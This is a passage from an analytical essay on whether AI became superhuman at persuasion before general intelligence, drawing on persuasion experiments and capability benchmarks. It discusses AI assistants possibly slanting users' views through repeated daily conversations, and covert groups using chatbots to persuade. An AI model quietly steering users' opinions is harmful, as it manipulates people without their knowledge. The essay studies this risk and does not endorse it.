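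Poungpeth and colleagues also did not measure which views the models used the techniques to support, and Altman's worry about accidental persuasion depends on this. A model that used logic equally often for and against each view would score just as high in this audit but would not have the effect Altman worries about.

Outside researchers have trouble studying people's real conversations with chatbots because the conversations are private. *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, a 2026 opinion article in Daily Maverick, contrasts them with political advertising, where journalists and public outcry can expose a dishonest campaign. If a chatbot gives each user a different argument, no outsider sees the whole campaign. AI companies have records of the conversations, but they usually don't know what a user believed beforehand.

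### The dispute over missing effects

By autumn 2026, AI had beaten skilled human persuaders in experiments, but there was no clear case of it changing public opinion. Linch, writing for the research group Forethought in October, considered this gap important evidence about AI's persuasive ability. The experiments alone would suggest that AI is at least as persuasive as the median professional. Linch placed it lower, between the median human and the median professional, because its visible influence seemed too small for a professional-level persuader. He described this estimate as an overall impression, with moderate uncertainty.

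That inference works only under Linch's broad definition of persuasion, which includes getting people's attention. Under a narrower definition, the same facts show an AI that is skilled at persuasion but has no audience.

Simon, writing in September, expects AI's influence to remain restricted for the foreseeable future because people's attention is limited and their views are hard to shift even when they are listening. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political-science preprint from May, similarly predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce on a large scale. It predicts that AI will matter more by helping groups with few resources produce content and monitor people, and by letting states build their preferred narratives into the technology.

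The cost estimates support Simon's argument about campaigns that have to recruit an audience. The argument applies much less to a company or government that controls a popular assistant, a limit reflected in the preprint's concern about state control.

#### How much could go unnoticed

Effects on voters are hard to see, which makes the lack of visible effects weaker evidence. Suppose a campaign's chatbot reaches a tenth of all voters and wins the support of 3% of the people it talks to. That would be an enormous success, but it would raise the candidate's support by only 0.3 percentage points. Polls usually include one or two thousand people, and a pollster would need about 440,000 in each of two polls to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

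A campaign could measure such an effect much more cheaply by randomly choosing which voters to contact, but it would have little reason to tell its opponents the result. The absence of visible effects is therefore stronger evidence against a dramatic change in public opinion than against modest gains by particular campaigns.

#### Whether anyone is trying

AI can't have much influence if few people use it to persuade. The models that beat professional canvassers came out only months before the debate, and organisations take time to change how they work. Slow adoption will become a weaker explanation each year. If AI raises three times as much money per conversation as a professional, charities have a strong reason to adopt it. If they continue not to, that would suggest the advantage disappears outside a paid survey.

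Developers' restrictions may also limit the use of AI for persuasion. OpenAI bans disinformation and fake online engagement, and requires users to disclose when people are talking to an automated system. But the models rarely refused to argue about policy. In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, chatbots from four companies agreed to persuade people in every conversation of the first experiment, and only one conversation in the second contained a refusal. The rules might deter a charity or a registered campaign that fears losing its account, but they poorly explain the lack of visible effects from covert groups, which can lie about their purpose or use open models.

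#### Slow effects

AI might also change opinions too gradually for anyone to notice. Wardle (2026) notes that research on using language models to counter false beliefs has mostly measured short-term attitude changes in randomised trials. A single conversation loses most of its effect within months, but people who use an assistant every day might hear the same slant hundreds of times. No experiment has followed such users long enough to show whether the effects accumulate or level off, or whether users become more sceptical.

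This possibility is hard to rule out, which also makes it weak support for claims of great persuasive power. Companies could test it by giving a new model to randomly chosen users first and comparing their views with those of users still waiting for it. If the two groups' views diverged, that would confirm the danger Altman described in 2025, but not his 2023 prediction.

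## Whether persuasion advanced ahead of general ability

Altman's prediction also requires AI to become superhuman at persuasion long before it becomes superhuman at general intelligence. The experiments give rough dates for when AI beat various groups of human persuaders, and other tests show how well it did at different kinds of mental work around the same times.

### Measures of general ability

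Nobody has a direct test of general intelligence, so researchers use substitutes.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many tests into one number. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The index is useful for tracking the speed of progress, but no score on it corresponds to the ability of a human expert.

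METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks mostly involve software, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in March 2026.

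FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025, and that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems between those dates, so the two scores come from slightly different sets. The test covers only one subject, and scores now have little room to rise.

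ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported a best AI score of 0.50% at the March 2026 launch. In September, the foundation scored Astra at 62.7% with its standard software and at 99.9% with software that used features designed by OpenAI. Because the score changes so much with the surrounding software, it is hard to treat as a property of the model alone.

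| When researchers tested persuasion | Strongest human baseline that AI had matched or beaten | General ability at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Political consultants writing short messages, matched by GPT-4 | Epoch index 125.8, time horizon 3.5 minutes (both GPT-4) |
| 2024 | Professional writers' articles, matched by GPT-4o | Epoch index 142.3 (OpenAI's o1, December) |
| From October 2025 | Elite debaters in typed conversation, beaten by several models | Epoch index 150, time horizon 214 minutes (both GPT-5, August); FrontierMath Tier 4 about 5% (July) |
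| Spring 2026 | Professional canvassers, beaten in policy conversations and at raising donations, the latter by Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March); ARC-AGI-3 0.50% (March) |
| September 2026 | No stronger baseline | Epoch index 167, FrontierMath Tier 4 97.6%, ARC-AGI-3 62.7% (all GPT-6 Astra) |

The 2024 row comes from OpenAI's own tests in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and applies only to text.

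### When AI overtook the debaters

The table dates each result by when researchers collected the data, which makes persuasive ability appear to have arrived later, relative to general ability, than it did. A model that won in October 2025 could probably have won on the day it came out. Linch points out that academic studies of persuasion lag well behind the development of new models. Tests with fixed answers have hardly any such delay. The ARC Prize Foundation published Astra's score on the day OpenAI began releasing the model, whereas the contests with expert persuaders took seven months and needed thousands of listeners.

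The date when AI overtook the debaters depends on which models beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues used six: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Half of the conversations in the two experiments with debaters took place around November 2025 or earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 also came out that year, so the first models to beat the debaters were probably Claude Opus 4.1, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

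Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, lists the two Claude models as the strongest persuaders, followed by those from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but the ranking agrees with the researchers' statement that Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best. The models as a group clearly beat the debaters, and Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two strongest, came out in August 2025, so AI had very probably overtaken the debaters by that month.

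ChatGPT-4o could push the date back further. A ranking doesn't show whether it beat the debaters by itself, but a rough calculation suggests that it did. AI's average lead over the debaters in the first experiment was 6.0 percentage points. Suppose each of the three older models had a third of the conversations, and ChatGPT-4o was 3 points less persuasive than the other two. That is about the gap between the strongest and weakest leading models in the earlier British study. If ChatGPT-4o's lead over the debaters was *x*, then:

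average lead = (x + (x + 3) + (x + 3)) ÷ 3 = x + 2

An average of 6.0 points gives ChatGPT-4o a lead of about 4 points. It would have had no lead if the other two models had beaten the debaters by an average of 9 points, but that seems too large a gap between leading models.

The name ChatGPT-4o does not show which version the debaters faced, because OpenAI repeatedly updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT after releasing it in May 2024. The version matters because Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared two of them and found the March 2025 version 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a difference almost as large as ChatGPT-4o's estimated lead over the debaters. If the debaters faced something like the March 2025 version, the August 2024 version might only have tied with them.

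The effects measured in the two British studies point the same way. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, while the debaters moved people by 8.3 points before coaching and 9.7 after it. The two studies covered different policies, so these figures aren't directly comparable. The GPT-4o figures also average over several persuasion strategies, most of them weaker than the fact-heavy one used against the debaters, so they may understate how far GPT-4o could have moved people in the later contest.

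The crossing therefore most likely happened between August 2024 and August 2025. The exact month greatly affects the comparison with general ability, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, less than a third of that of GPT-5, released six months later.

Results from 2024 also show that AI did not overtake people in every format at once. An open model from that year only matched experienced debaters in the formal debates run by Belluzzo and colleagues, and OpenAI found GPT-4o less persuasive than people by voice. If Altman's prediction includes spoken persuasion, the date when AI surpassed people in typed conversation can't be used as the date the prediction came true.

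### The case that persuasion came first

AI models were not superhuman at general intelligence when they outperformed world-champion debaters at changing strangers' minds in typed conversation. In March 2026, after that result, the best model still scored only 0.50% on unfamiliar puzzles that people can solve without expertise.

Forecasters also expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take years longer. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, around the time AI beat the professional canvassers. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts' median date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. People selected for their forecasting record gave 2047.

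Other definitions give much earlier dates. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. Measured from October 2025, persuasion would lead weakly general AI by just under three years, the first general AI system by seven years and the experts' median date by about 25 years. Superhuman general intelligence should take longer than any of these milestones, so the forecasts support the order Altman predicted.

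The long forecasts deserve some scepticism, however. The Forecasting Research Institute itself said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 shows how quickly an apparent gap can close. Anyone who had cited those puzzles in March as evidence that AGI was far off would have had to reconsider by September, although the ARC Prize Foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI.

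The ranking of models gives some support to the idea that persuasion can advance separately from general ability. Clark ranks Claude Opus 4.1 above the newer GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, so persuasive ability evidently does not just follow a model's release date. But the newer models were probably tested in later experiments with different listeners and human opponents, which makes this comparison weaker than one within a single experiment.

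### The case that it did not

AI approached or passed human experts in several skills, including persuasion, at about the same time. Between July 2025 and September 2026, it went from failing almost all of FrontierMath's hardest problems to solving almost all of them. METR's longest measured time horizon more than quadrupled between GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview. If AI became exceptional at mathematics and software within about a year of beating the debaters, it is not clear that Altman was right to single out persuasion.

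Hacking is an awkward comparison for him because OpenAI rated both abilities. In August 2024 the company rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity, so persuasion was ahead at first. In September 2026 it gave Astra its highest risk rating, Critical, for cybersecurity. No model that it rated for persuasion scored above Medium. The ratings are consistent with an early lead for persuasion that did not last, but they do not prove that hacking overtook it, because OpenAI changed its definitions in the meantime and stopped rating models for persuasion.

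Altman's prediction could still be right despite faster progress in other abilities. He predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it became superhuman in general intelligence, and an ability that starts close to the human level can pass it early even if it improves slowly. Persuasion may be such an ability, since GPT-3 already wrote messages about as persuasive as ordinary people's in 2022. Mathematics and hacking are also only parts of general intelligence, so AI could be superhuman at both, and at persuasion, for years before it was superhuman at almost everything.

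Progress in persuasion is also hard to compare with progress in mathematics because the two are measured so differently. A model can go from 5% to 97.6% on a mathematics test because every problem has an answer, but no persuader can move listeners who already fully agree. In the tuition-fee experiments by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about 50% more effect with four models from 2025 than with a model from 2024. That is fast progress by the standards of persuasion research, although it is modest beside the gains in mathematics scores. Linch thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities substantially less well than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics, so some progress may have gone unmeasured.

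A more serious objection is that the contests tested only a small part of persuasion. Linch, who defines persuasion broadly, reserves "genuinely superhuman" for AI that is meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects. By that standard, AI has not reached Altman's first milestone, superhuman persuasion, and could still reach his second, superhuman general intelligence, before it. A general AI that plans and learns better than any person might master most other work before it learned how to build a mass movement, partly because movements take years to grow.

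### Why "well before" is hard to test

Testing the "well before" claim requires a starting point and an end point. The evidence that AI beats debaters gives a reasonable starting point for one narrow kind of persuasion, but the end point is harder to choose.

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which Clark quotes, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks, and suggests that AI might reach that level within the next decade or two. This is a natural reading of "superhuman at general intelligence", but it compares AI with groups of experts, whereas the persuasion contests compared it with individuals. Superhuman persuasion is more likely to come first if AI only has to beat one debater at a time. Holding persuasion to the same standard would require AI to out-persuade a whole campaign team, including its speechwriters,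 pollsters and canvassers, which nobody has tested.

Under a lower standard for general ability, persuasion has a much smaller lead, if any. Clark thinks people can reasonably debate whether today's models already count as general intelligence, and considers them "in the ballpark". Someone who accepted Astra as superhuman in general would date that milestone to September 2026, at most about two years, and possibly only one, after AI overtook the debaters. People could disagree about whether that gap counts as "well before".

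Altman could have avoided most of this by stating his terms in 2023. For example:

- **Superhuman persuasion** means that a model changes opinions significantly more than champion debaters do in typed conversations, when the debaters have had weeks to prepare.
- **Superhuman general intelligence** means that one system outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.
- **Well before** means at least three years, counted from the release of the first model that meets each definition.

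Under those terms, a start date of August 2025 would make the prediction false if superhuman general intelligence arrived before August 2028, and true otherwise. An earlier start, based on ChatGPT-4o, would move the deadline to some point between August 2027 and August 2028. If the definition required AI to win in spoken or face-to-face conversation, the three-year period would not have started yet, because no experiment has shown AI beating skilled persuaders in those settings.
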